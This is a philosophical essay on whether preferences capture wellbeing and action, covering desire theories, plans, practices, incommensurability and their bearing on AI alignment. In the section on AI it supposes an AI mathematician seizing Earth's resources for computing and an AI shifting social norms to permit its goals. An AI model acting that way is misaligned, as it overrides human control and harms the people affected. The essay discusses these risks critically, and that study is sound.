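A better response is that manipulation can wrong people without making them worse off. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get the reluctant man to adopt. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that steering people's choices is acceptable if they approve by their own standards. The government's manipulation passes this test but still seems wrong. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, credits Paul and Sunstein with the explanation that people in such cases approve only because their values have changed. The same would apply to users who are grateful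 to an AI system that altered what they want. But the man may still have a better life than he would have had otherwise.

This response works for him because he has gained a child he loves. It is less convincing for a woman whose family trained her from birth to want only to serve her husband. If that life genuinely attracts her and she gets it, the theory implies that it is good for her, and that she has lost nothing unless another life would have satisfied her more. Anyone who rejects this has to say that something besides satisfaction matters, such as the goods her life lacks or how she acquired her preferences.

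## Do preferences guide action, or do the reasons behind them?

The four women in the village all prefer it to the city, but they would give different reasons. An economist who only wants to predict whether they will move may not care about those reasons. On the standard model of action, knowing what people want and believe is enough.

### Desires and beliefs

Suppose a man goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes the kettle is there. His desire supplies the goal and his belief the means. Philosophers call this the belief-desire model, or the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume, who thought that reason alone could never move anyone to act. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the desire and the belief together cause the action and justify it, in the limited sense of showing what appealed to the man about it. Decision theory is a numerical version of the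 same model, with utilities in place of desires and probabilities in place of beliefs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire identifies it with a disposition to act. In a more careful version, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes cases like that of a woman with a stutter, who is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. But the definition still includes some dispositions that are not desires. For example, a nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and that belief may make her serve that way even though she doesn't want to double-fault.

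### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this disposition might explain why the man turns on a particular radio, but that it "does not make the act sensible".

Elizabeth Anscombe had made a similar point in *Intention* (1957) about someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If we ask what he wants it for and he replies that he just wants it, we don't understand him, but we begin to if he says that he loves the smell or wants to have something to call his own. Anscombe concluded that people who want a thing must see it as desirable in some respect, though they may be wrong about it. Philosophers call this the guise of the good.

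The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of it in terms of reasons. In his view, people who want something keep finding their attention drawn to considerations that seem to count in its favour. A man who wants a new computer reads the advertisements eagerly, and the features of each new model strike him as reasons to buy one. He need not believe they are good reasons. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) gives the example of someone who is annoyed with a colleague. It may seem to this person that he has a reason to mention an incident at a department meeting because it shows the colleague in a bad light, even though he judges on reflection that this is not a good reason. According to Scanlon, these seeming reasons move people, and desire is not a separate source of motivation.

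Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, object that a very young child can want its mother to cuddle it long before it has any idea of a reason. They also doubt that seeming reasons are what the radio man lacks. Suppose he keeps thinking how nice it would be if every radio nearby were on. He might still deny that he wants this and seek professional help to get rid of the thought, which would then be a second symptom of his obsession. Copp and Sobel suggest that he lacks a rich enough set of dispositions. People who really want something usually make plans to get it, think about it, and object when someone stops them.

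Smithies and Weiss offer a different diagnosis in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. They think the problem is that the radio man feels no attraction to turning on radios. If doing so attracted him for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it, even if he saw no value in it. They distinguish attraction from compulsion, since an urge to vomit can be irresistible without making vomiting appealing. Other philosophers deny that attraction is enough to give someone a reason. Davidson mentioned a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, and Jonathan Dancy argues that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly. Smithies and Weiss reply that the man does have a reason to drink the paint, but a much weaker one than his reason not to make himself ill.

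This diagnosis explains the child's case better than Scanlon's, because a cuddle attracts even a child who has no concept of a reason. It also fits the version of the preference satisfaction theory that counts only genuine attraction, which correctly implies that turning on radios does the radio man no good. He still poses a serious problem for anyone who infers what is good for people from their behaviour alone, because he behaves much like someone who loves radios.

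### Do we want things because they are good?

The guise of the good also suggests an objection to the preference satisfaction theory, which is that it has the order of explanation backwards. People who want to write a great novel usually want to because they think it would be a good thing to do, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on wellbeing quotes Aristotle's remark that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire", and concludes that it is quite implausible that satisfying a desire is what makes anything good for people.

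A subjectivist can answer that the objection confuses people's reasons for wanting something with what makes it good for them. A man loves his wife because she is witty and kind, but his marriage may be good for him because he loves her. Similarly, a woman who wants to write a great novel may think it would be good because of the qualities she admires in great novels. The theory explains why writing it would be good *for her*, and not for an equally talented neighbour who would rather garden.

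Some desires, such as a preference for vanilla over chocolate or a young child's desire for a cuddle, don't depend on an opinion about what is good.

The objection is harder to answer when the opinion is false. Suppose a man spends twenty years copying out a guru's sayings because he thinks they are profound, but they are nonsense. He gets what he wants, but it is hard to believe that he benefits as much as he would have if the sayings had been wise. An informed desire theory can't easily correct his mistake, because the information it allows must be non-evaluative. A better reply is that he wanted to preserve some wisdom, not to copy out those particular words whatever they were worth, and so he has failed to get what he wanted. This saves the theory only if some things are wise or profound regardless of what anyone wants. A subjectivist about wellbeing can accept that, since the theory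 is only about what is good for people. But then we can't tell whether the man's preference is satisfied without knowing his reason for it.

### Wanting and valuing

People sometimes act on desires that they wish they didn't have. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but also wants to abstain. The man wants to act on his desire to abstain, which Frankfurt called a second-order desire, meaning a desire about another desire. A second addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on. If both men take the drug, a ranking based on their choices will put the drug first for both, but only the first man is acting against his own will.

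One objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order desire is only a desire. If the addict's craving has no authority just because he has it, it is unclear why his wish to be rid of the craving should have any. He may also have mixed feelings about that wish, and we would then need a third-order desire to settle the matter, and perhaps a fourth. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with one of his desires, and he later wrote about being wholehearted. However, this reply depends heavily on identification, and it is not obvious what identification is if it is more than another desire.

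In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) drew a different distinction, taken from Plato, between wanting to do something and valuing it, or judging it worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may strongly want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, yet see no value at all in doing so. Watson thought this distinction avoided the regress, because people deciding what to do normally ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on.

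But people can also wholeheartedly do things they don't think are best, as Watson himself acknowledged in 1987. A nurse with an early shift may go dancing until three in the morning and enjoy all of it, while judging throughout that she ought to be in bed. It is hard to believe that the dancing does her no good, yet that would follow if only the satisfaction of her values counted towards her wellbeing. Her better judgement also isn't the only thing that can count as really hers. Scanlon describes a man who is convinced that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider them whenever he makes plans. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish he didn't need the reminder, because his spontaneous reactions are part of what he is like too.

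### Commitment

Amartya Sen made a related distinction, between sympathy and commitment, in *Rational Fools*, a 1977 article that criticised how economists connected choice with self-interest. If a woman is upset to hear that someone is torturing prisoners, her concern is sympathy, and helping the prisoners makes her feel better. If the torture doesn't make her worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that is worse for them than another available one, so Sen concluded that people's choices can diverge from their own welfare.

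His story of two boys who find two apples, one large and one small, shows why the reason for a choice matters. The first boy politely invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, because he got the apple he would have chosen.

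The reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. But his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it only to be polite. He would have made the same choice either way, but a choice made out of politeness wouldn't show which apple was better for him.

An economist who counts moral commitments as part of a person's overall preferences, as Hausman recommends, can still predict that the boy will take the small apple. Sen's argument shows only that we can't conclude the small apple is better for him until we know why he would take it.

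### Does everyone who acts see some good in it?

Scanlon holds that judging that one has a reason can be enough to move a rational person to act. Michael Smith defended the Humean view against this kind of claim in 1987 by comparing how beliefs and desires should change when they don't match the world. A man who finds no milk in the fridge should stop believing there is some, but he can go on wanting milk there and may go out and buy it. Smith argued that acting for a reason involves having a goal, and that having a goal is a kind of desire, since it need not be given up when the world doesn't match it. On this view, anyone who acts on a judgement must also have a desire, even if it is only the desire to do what she has reason to do.

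Scanlon thinks no such desire is needed, because acting on one's judgements is part of being rational. Copp and Sobel reply that the difference may be little more than wording, because the disposition to act on one's judgements that Scanlon includes in rationality works much as a desire would.

Neil Sinhababu, who defended the Humean theory in *Humean Nature* (2017), explains the experiences Scanlon describes differently. In his view, desires direct people's attention and move them to act. Hunger makes a woman notice every bakery and dwell on how good the bread would taste. The taste strikes her as a reason to go in, but this is an effect of her desire, not its source. This explanation is plausible for hunger but less clearly right for someone who had no interest in a charity until she read about its work, though a Humean can say that she already wanted to help people and has learned a new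 way to do it.

Other philosophers doubt that people always see something good in what they want. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people who are furious or envious often want to harm someone, sometimes themselves. He also described a politician who devoted his youth to helping people everywhere and now cares only about his family and friends. The politician still knows how much good he could do but no longer wants to do it. His case refutes the claim that people want everything they think is good, but not the claim that they want only what they think is good.

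Milton's Satan seems to want evil because it is evil. Anscombe argued that even Satan sees something good in what he does, the freedom of refusing to submit. David Velleman objected that this would make him "a rather sappy Satan". *The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the debate, also discusses Kieran Setiya's example of a father who runs out of a burning house without trying to save his family. The father can consistently say that the danger was his reason for running and that it didn't justify running at all. Defenders of the doctrine that people always see some good in their actions can reply that escape still appeared good to him, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer to people who know the lines are equal. That may be true of the father, but if every impulse to act counts as an appearance of the good, the doctrine tells us little.

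The doctrine is probably false as a claim about every desire, but a weaker claim is enough to show that rankings leave something out. People's preferences between options usually depend on something further, such as values, fears or more basic desires. Humeans can accept this. Nobody has a basic desire for one savings account over another. A man prefers one because he wants to keep his money safe and believes that its bank is less likely to fail.

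### Two people with the same ranking

Suppose Ruth and Colin are each selling a used car with a hidden fault. Each would rather tell the buyer about it than say nothing, and would rather say nothing than lie. Ruth ranks the options by how far they deceive the buyer. Colin cares only about money and is afraid that the buyer will catch him. These invented figures show how he sees his options, including a fourth that neither of them has considered yet:

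| Option | Extra money from the sale | Expected cost of getting caught | Colin's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the buyer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Say nothing | $200 | $500 | −$300 |
| Lie | $300 | $1,000 | −$700 |
| Lie with no chance of getting caught | $300 | $0 | $300 |

A utility function that assigns 3, 2 and 1 to the first three options perfectly represents how both people rank them, but it doesn't determine what number the fourth should get. Colin will put the safe lie first, and Ruth will put it last, tied with the other lie. Asking them to rank the first three options again, however many times, wouldn't help us predict this, because among those three the more honest option is always the safer one.

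An economist could object that Ruth and Colin never had the same preferences. Their rankings of every possible option would differ, and with those rankings we could predict their choices without knowing their reasons. This is true, but nobody has such a ranking, so predicting what people will prefer in a new situation requires extrapolating from a few comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that, without the reasons for a preference, a system that learns from people's choices is unlikely to extend that preference to new options in ways the person would endorse.

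The ranking leaves out Ruth's idea of honesty. "Honest" is what philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a thick concept, because it both describes and evaluates. When we call a seller honest, we say something about how she treats her buyers and praise her for it. "Good" and "better" are thin concepts, because they evaluate a thing but barely describe it, and "preferred" is thin in the same way.

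*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that it is too simple to treat many concepts such as honesty as measurable features of each option, like its price, and estimate how much weight a person gives them. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Honesty is similar. If Ruth's buyer is a mechanic who has already found the fault, she deceives nobody by saying nothing. To predict that she will be happy to keep quiet, we need to understand what counts as deceiving someone, which would be hard to write down as a list of observable facts. John McDowell argued that this may be impossible, because an outsider who didn't see why people admired honesty would not know how to apply the word to new cases. Other philosophers think that we can always separate the description from the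 praise, at least in principle.

People don't always know their own reasons, so asking them won't always reveal those reasons. Copp and Sobel discuss Smith's example of a vain man who goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror. He goes there to look at himself, but he would sincerely deny it. Colin, too, may sincerely believe that he is honest, because he has never had the chance to lie without risk of getting caught.

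## Is acting always a matter of bringing about preferred outcomes?

On the belief-desire model, people prefer some states of the world to others, and all action is an attempt to produce the preferred ones. A man who goes to the kitchen for tea fits this model. If somebody had met him in the hall with a cup, he would have had what he wanted and no reason to go any further. Several philosophers have replied that much of what people do, including a good deal of what matters most to them, does not fit the model.

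### Plans

Suppose a woman can spend a week in August by the sea or in the mountains, and likes the two equally. In March she settles on the sea. She has learned nothing new and still thinks the mountains would be just as good, but she now looks up trains to the coast and turns down an invitation for that week. Michael Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, argued that we need intentions as well as desires and beliefs to explain this. Intentions are parts of plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in as they go.

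Bratman thought that intentions control what people do, have inertia, and serve as starting points for further reasoning. If nothing goes wrong, the woman will get on the train. She doesn't reopen the question every morning, which would waste her time and make it hard for anyone to rely on her. Because she has settled where to go, she can start working out how to get there. Her ranking of the two holidays doesn't explain any of this, because they are still tied.

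Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, when he knows he can't hit both targets. It makes sense for him to aim at both and see which he hits, but it would be irrational to intend to hit both.

Other philosophers try to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. Mintoff says in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* that Robert Audi's account implies that people who adopt an intention to mow a lawn come to want to mow it more than to do anything else. If so, the woman must have come to prefer the sea in March, though she judges it no better than before. Mintoff objects that accounts like this break the connection between preferring something and judging it preferable.

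Sinhababu defends the reduction in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. A wish to get away, together with a belief that going to the coast is a way to do it, would lead someone to look up trains. But the woman believes the same about the mountains, so something else must explain why she is looking up trains to the coast. A Humean could add that she wants to stick to her decision, but then she must already have made one.

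Deciding to do something doesn't in itself give people a reason to do it. If it did, a man could give himself a reason to drink a can of paint just by deciding to. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, holds that an intention only requires people to carry it out or repudiate it, and that they can repudiate it for no reason. Intentions are useful when reasons don't settle a choice. Someone torn between law and medicine may find that neither career is better. Once she has chosen medicine, her intention keeps her from going back and forth between the two, though it doesn't make medicine the better career.

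Bratman's argument is compatible with much of the standard picture, since the woman still goes to the coast because she wants a holiday. But it counts against the idea that people's current preferences and beliefs are enough to determine what they should do next.

### Chess and friendship

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), describes a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child candy for playing, and more for winning. As long as candy is all the child wants, the child has every reason to cheat. But the child may come to care about playing well. MacIntyre writes in *After Virtue* that a child who cheats after that will be defeating "not me [the adult], but himself or herself".

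MacIntyre calls the candy an external good, because there are other ways to get it. The insights and skills of chess are internal goods, because people can get them only by playing chess or something very like it. He uses the word "practice" for a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People gain a practice's internal goods by trying to meet those standards, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what is worth achieving. Chess, farming and architecture are practices, but noughts and crosses, planting turnips and bricklaying are not. As *Missing the point?* (2026) explains, the internal goods of portrait painting include both excellent portraits and "the good of a certain kind of life", that of a painter.

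The child could not have ranked the goods of chess before learning to play. In *The Retrieval of Ethics*, Talbot Brewer argues that many of the best things in life are like this, and he calls them dialectical activities. People begin with only a vague sense of what is good about them and understand it better by taking part, which lets them take part better. His examples include friendship, conversation, philosophy and art. He opposes what he calls the "world-making conception of agency", on which every action gets its point from the state of affairs it is meant to produce.

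Suppose a student makes friends with a classmate because he is funny. At twenty, she thinks a good friend is good company. By forty, after his divorce and her illness, she thinks friendship has more to do with honesty and being there in hard times. She would say that she now understands better what she was doing all along, not that she has replaced one goal with another.

Brewer says that desires for dialectical activities are more like love than like orders to change the world. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this makes it hard to see how anyone could fulfil such desires or fail to. Yet someone who loves philosophy may want to write a paper on a certain topic, and fulfils that desire by writing it. The objection is right about particular acts. If the woman wants to reach her friend's hospital bed by six and her train is late, she has failed. But no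 state of affairs would count as having completed the friendship, so Brewer's point still holds for the activity as a whole.

A preference satisfaction theorist could say that the woman always preferred to be a good friend, whatever that turned out to involve. This is plausible, but as with the man who copied out his guru's sayings, we can't tell from her preference alone whether she has got what she wanted.

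### Bringing wine to dinner

Suppose one guest brings a bottle of wine to a friend's dinner, and another leaves the price of the bottle in cash on the table. The host could buy the same wine with the money, or something she would like better, but she would probably feel insulted. That feeling is an outcome too, but it is a response to what the cash expresses.

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, builds a theory of rational action on cases of this kind. People value things in many ways, such as by loving, respecting, admiring or standing in awe of them, and on her theory an action is rational if it adequately expresses those attitudes. She holds that people care about states of affairs because they care about the people, animals and things involved, so states of affairs have only extrinsic value. For example, a son may sit with his unconscious, dying mother because he loves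 her, even though he knows he can't change anything for her. Anderson uses the theory to criticise treating some goods as commodities, as in commercial surrogate motherhood, and to question cost-benefit analysis of environmental protection.

Expressing an attitude isn't enough if the results are bad. A father who holds his sick daughter's hand when he could be driving her to hospital expresses his love for her poorly, because loving people includes caring about what happens to them. Anderson's theory is therefore most convincing as the claim that how people act matters in addition to the results.

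### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer draws a more radical conclusion in *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in The Gradient. Building on MacIntyre, Grietzer argues that rational people align their actions with practices instead of having goals. Practices are networks of actions, habits, standards and resources that sustain and develop themselves. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly", so someone who cares about honesty tries to promote honesty honestly. Grietzer calls this eudaimonic rationality, after the Greek word for flourishing.

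The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who listed many qualities that make mathematics good, such as elegance, rigour and usefulness. These qualities can conflict, but Tao noticed that work with one of them tends to lead to work with the others. He suggested that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and helps to carry it forward. He illustrated this with Szemerédi's theorem, which roughly states that any dense enough set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Mathematicians have proved it in several very different ways, and the proofs led to new work in several fields.

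On Grietzer's account, Tao's mathematician tries to shape the future of mathematics by contributing something excellent to it. We could instead describe her as wanting as much good mathematics as possible and believing that excellent work is the way to get it, but Grietzer thinks this is artificial. If that were her goal, she might do better to give up mathematics and lobby for research grants.

This way of acting makes sense only under what Grietzer calls the material efficacy condition, which requires that excellence now reliably lead to more excellence later. Grietzer claims only that, in ordinary circumstances, excellent mathematics is roughly the best *mathematical* way to get more of it, not the best way of any kind. Grietzer's example of an exception is a billionaire who promises $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie do some long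 division by hand. The long division would then do more for future mathematics than any excellent work Lurie could do that day.

Grietzer has the unusual view that the usefulness of quantum physics is evidence that it is worth pursuing for its own sake, because it belongs to a flourishing whole. People often defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology that came out of it, which might suggest that the physics is valuable only as a means.

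This inference is risky, because some bad activities also sustain themselves. In a feud, each act of revenge provokes another, and families can become very skilled at revenge. Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves, and also requires that excellence in a practice go along with many smaller things that seem worth having, as it does in mathematics. A feud presumably fails that test. But then most of the evidence that a practice is good comes from these smaller things, and the fact that it promotes itself mainly shows that it will last.

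### An honest job applicant

For qualities such as honesty and kindness, Grietzer offers a first attempt at a formula. It rates each act for the quality in question, and then adds two utilities:

value of an act = utility of the act's own honesty + utility of the expected total honesty of the agent's later acts

Both utilities are bounded, meaning that they can't exceed a certain maximum, and the one for later acts has a lower maximum.

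Suppose a woman is being interviewed for a job as a fact-checker, which would give her far more opportunities for honest work than she has now. She can be completely open, keep quiet about finding the newspaper a little dull, or lie about her experience. Suppose also that each act's honesty is rated out of 10, and that this rating is the utility of the act's own honesty. The total rating she can expect from her later acts, *T*, has a utility of 3 × *T* / (*T* + 100), which is always less than 3.

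| What she does | Honesty of the act | Expected later total (*T*) | Utility of later honesty | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is completely open | 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Keeps quiet about the dullness | 9.5 | 300 | 2.25 | 11.75 |
| Lies about her experience | 0 | 900 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If she simply wanted as much honesty as possible in her life, she should lie, because 0 + 900 is more than 10 + 100 or 9.5 + 300. According to the formula, she should instead keep quiet about the dullness. Doing so gives up a little honesty now for a lot more later, but no amount of later honesty could make up for the lie.

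This is itself a utility function, and Grietzer acknowledges in the essay's notes that people who think this way may still count as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking function. So the claim that rational people don't have goals is less radical than it sounds. Grietzer denies only that they judge actions mainly by separately valuable outcomes. Suppose two histories of the world are identical except that the applicant lies at the interview in one and tells the truth in the other. An agent who cared only about outcomes would be almost indifferent between them, but the applicant's utilities for them differ by 10.

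The formula has an odd consequence, because today's act counts for more than tomorrow's. On the evening before the interview, what she will say there is still a later act. Complete openness would give a later total of 10 + 100 = 110, with a utility of about 1.57, and lying would still give 900, with a utility of 2.7. So that evening she prefers to lie the next day, but in the interview she prefers not to. Grietzer can partly avoid this reversal, because the formula rates thoughts as well as acts, and planning to lie may itself be dishonest enough to rule the plan out. Otherwise, she needs something like Bratman's stable intentions to stay honest.

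### Can we call everything a preference?

Defenders of the standard picture can reply to all these challenges that an outcome can be a whole history of the world, including what people do and how they do it. On this view, the son prefers a history in which he sits with his mother, the child comes to prefer winning fairly to winning by cheating, and the applicant prefers not to lie. Brewer complains that philosophers treat actions done for their own sake in this way, as "limiting cases" in which people act to bring it about that they act.

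The reply can always succeed. If we assign 1 to the history in which a person does exactly what they in fact do, and 0 to every other history, their behaviour maximises this function. But the same method works for the man who turns on radios, and for someone who does the opposite of whatever he did yesterday. A theory that fits every possible behaviour doesn't explain why people do one thing and not another.

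How much force this has depends on what an outcome can include. If outcomes include only what an action leaves behind, such as who ends up with how much money, the standard picture makes real predictions, and honest people refute it. If outcomes can include anything, nothing could refute it. Between these extremes, describing honesty as a preference can still be informative. Someone who says that Ruth, the honest car seller, prefers histories in which she deceives nobody has predicted how she will treat her next buyer, and could be wrong. But most of the explanation comes from the idea of deceiving someone, and very little from expressing it as a ranking.

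Redescribing an act as a way of bringing about a preferred outcome can also misrepresent what people care about. If a man visits a friend in hospital in order to bring about a history in which he visits her, he is focused on his own act, when she would rather he came to see how she was.

The unrestricted version cannot work as a theory of wellbeing. If everyone's most preferred history is whichever one includes their actual behaviour, then everyone always gets what they most prefer, including the addict who longs to stop. Preference satisfaction theorists therefore need preferences that people could fail to satisfy.

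### If a good life consists partly in activity

Aristotle held that flourishing is a kind of activity. The preference satisfaction theory can accommodate much of this, because people can prefer doing things to having them done, an idea that Nozick's experience machine also appeals to. A woman who wants to write a novel won't be satisfied if a ghostwriter writes one in her name, though she might be delighted if a cleaner cleaned her bathroom. But "I want a novel" and "I want a clean bathroom" have the same form, so anyone who wants to help her needs to know whether she values the result or the work.

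The chess case is harder for a theory that counts only current preferences, because it implies that the candy is good for the child but the lessons are not. The summative theory does better, because if the child comes to love chess, the satisfactions of later years count in favour of learning it. But they count only because the child will come to want them, not because chess is worth doing well. Suppose another child learned noughts and crosses instead and came to love it just as much. The summative theory implies that the two children gain equally. Someone who agrees with MacIntyre can say that the chess player gains more, because chess develops abilities that noughts and crosses cannot.

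MacIntyre's idea might also explain why nearly all parents would prefer that their son not spend his life counting blades of grass. Counting grass has hardly any standards of excellence and no history of people improving on one another's work. This explains the preference better than the unimportance of grass does, since chess pieces are unimportant too.

But activity can't be the whole of a good life. A warm bath or a morning without pain is good for people even though they achieve nothing by it. And someone who plays the violin superbly but has always hated it doesn't seem to benefit much from the skill. Resonance matters here as much as it did for opera. The most plausible view is again a hybrid, on which excellent activity is good for people who are drawn to it but would be less good for them if it were trivial.

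### From human practices to AI

Grietzer mainly argues that AI systems should think in terms of practices as well. One reason is that systems built to optimise outcomes can't properly support people whose flourishing has this structure. Another is stability. If a government sets up a secret police force to protect democracy, and increases its funding whenever it reports finding an agitator, the force will probably grow and distort the government's aims. Grietzer thinks an AI system that pursues goals by any means could similarly develop parts that work against its original purpose. If the system instead promoted honesty honestly, every part of it would have to be honest too, and each success would reinforce the habit.

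Grietzer recognises that practices may not restrain an AI system enough. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, but it is less clear whether she is when she takes the bus to her office. An AI mathematician might similarly regard taking over the Earth's resources for computing power as part of its work. Grietzer answers that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern how an agent engages in every practice. A reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Grietzer's earlier version of the proposal, called it meaningless or tautological. Grietzer replied that it has content because only some qualities reliably promote themselves. That is a fair reply about the definition, but it doesn't show that human kindness would reliably promote itself in an AI system, whose training and circumstances are very different from a human's.

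Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, worries about combining virtues with goals, though not in reply to Grietzer. An AI system that wants both to fill the world with pleasure and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permit what it wants. Byrnes suspects the goal would eventually override the virtues because virtues are "squishy", but he isn't sure. Grietzer could answer that a system guided entirely by practices would have no such goal. But Byrnes thinks advanced systems will need some desires about outcomes, and it is hard to see how a system could run a hospital without any.

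*Aligning to Virtues*, a related proposal, recommends virtues partly because people agree about them more than they do about other values. One commenter replied that people agree on the words but disagree enormously about how to apply them, and that a system committed to playing fair might lose to a ruthless one. The commenter seems right about agreement, since two people can both praise loyalty but disagree about whether an employee should report a colleague's fraud.

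The weakest step in Grietzer's argument is from how people think to how AI systems must think. Grietzer holds that a system can support human lives only if its deliberation shares the structure of human deliberation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI system's motives needn't be especially human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Much human help works similarly. A piano tuner has to know what a pianist will listen for, but she doesn't have to love music, or deliberate about it, as a pianist does.

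## Do people have complete and stable preferences to be found?

Anyone who sets out to satisfy a person's preferences first has to find out what they are. This assumes that the person ranks the options, and that the ranking stays the same however we ask about it. The first assumption, completeness, is one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they thought it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

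### Two careers and $1,000

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose a woman has thought hard about both careers and prefers neither. We might conclude that she is indifferent between them. But then the law firm offers her an extra $1,000 to join. She would rather have the legal career with the money than without it, yet she is as torn between law and music as before. The argument runs:

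1. She prefers neither law nor music to the other.
2. She prefers law with $1,000 to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with $1,000 to music.
4. If law and music had been equal in her eyes, anything she preferred to law she would also have preferred to music.
5. So law and music were not equal in her eyes, and her preferences do not rank them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument, though versions of it for preferences go back to the 1950s. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how to represent such a person with several utility functions at once. She prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. In this invented example, she has two functions because she has no settled view of how much security matters compared with music:

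| | Utility if security matters more | Utility if music matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Law with $1,000 | 11 | 7 |
| Law | 10 | 6 |
| Music | 8 | 9 |

Both functions rank law with $1,000 above law alone, so she prefers law with the money. They rank music and each version of law in opposite orders, so she has no preference between music and either version.

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether people respond this way. They asked one group to compare careers as a lawyer and an artist, and another to compare two law firms. Of the 42 people who ranked neither law nor art higher, 33 still ranked neither higher when the legal career came with two additional holidays. In the law firm comparison, only 9 of 92 did so, and most of the rest chose the firm with the extra holidays.

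However, the argument also works only if people regard the holidays as an improvement. Only 20 of the 33 said that the legal career with extra holidays was better than the one without them. The others may have thought two holidays too trivial to matter, in which case their answers don't show that the careers were unequal. Still, nearly half of the 42 gave the full pattern, and only one person gave it for the law firms.

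### No common unit, or no answer yet?

In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Some philosophers use the word only when neither of two things is better and they are not equal. In Chang's sense, incommensurable things can still be easy to rank. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's wellbeing.

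Chang thinks the two careers are comparable too, but that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the more creative, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To show that we can still compare them, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a hack. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hack. If a small difference in creativity can't determine whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart, then Michelangelo is comparable with him too. But this principle about small differences may be as unreliable here as it is in the ancient puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap.

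Messerli and Reuter looked for evidence of parity. They took 71 people who ranked neither law nor architecture higher as a career and asked how many extra holidays would persuade them to choose one of the two. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, only the appeal of the holidays could decide the choice, so people who cared more about holidays should need fewer. They found no such correlation (r = −0.07), but a missing correlation in a single choice is weak evidence for parity.

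A more common reply to the small-improvement argument is that the woman does prefer one career but doesn't know which. Uncertainty would produce the same behaviour, because if one career might be worth $50,000 more to her than the other and she can't tell which, another $1,000 won't settle the matter. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is less likely, because the only question is how two desserts taste to someone now, and her own judgement normally settles that. She tastes a lemon sorbet and a warm apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. In case the cream makes too little difference for her to be sure of, Chang adds a second dollop and some cinnamon.

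The reply from uncertainty raises another problem for a preference satisfaction theorist. Something about the woman would have to make it true that she prefers music, even though she has considered everything she knows and has not ranked music higher. If what makes it true is the conclusion she would reach after much more reflection, the theory again relies on ideal preferences, and different ways of reflecting may lead her to different conclusions.

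Other philosophers think that "better" is vague, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate whether law or music is better. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl go further in *The case for comparability* (2022) and argue that the logic of words like "better" rules out incomparability altogether. One argument uses the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose music is incomparable with a whole range of legal careers, some good and some not. If music is good, it is better than the legal careers that aren't. If it is not good, the good legal careers are better than it. Either way, music is comparable with some of them. Risberg and Carlsson reply to arguments that use this principle in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024). The principle is most convincing if we already assume that a single scale runs from bad careers to good ones, which is close to what is in dispute.

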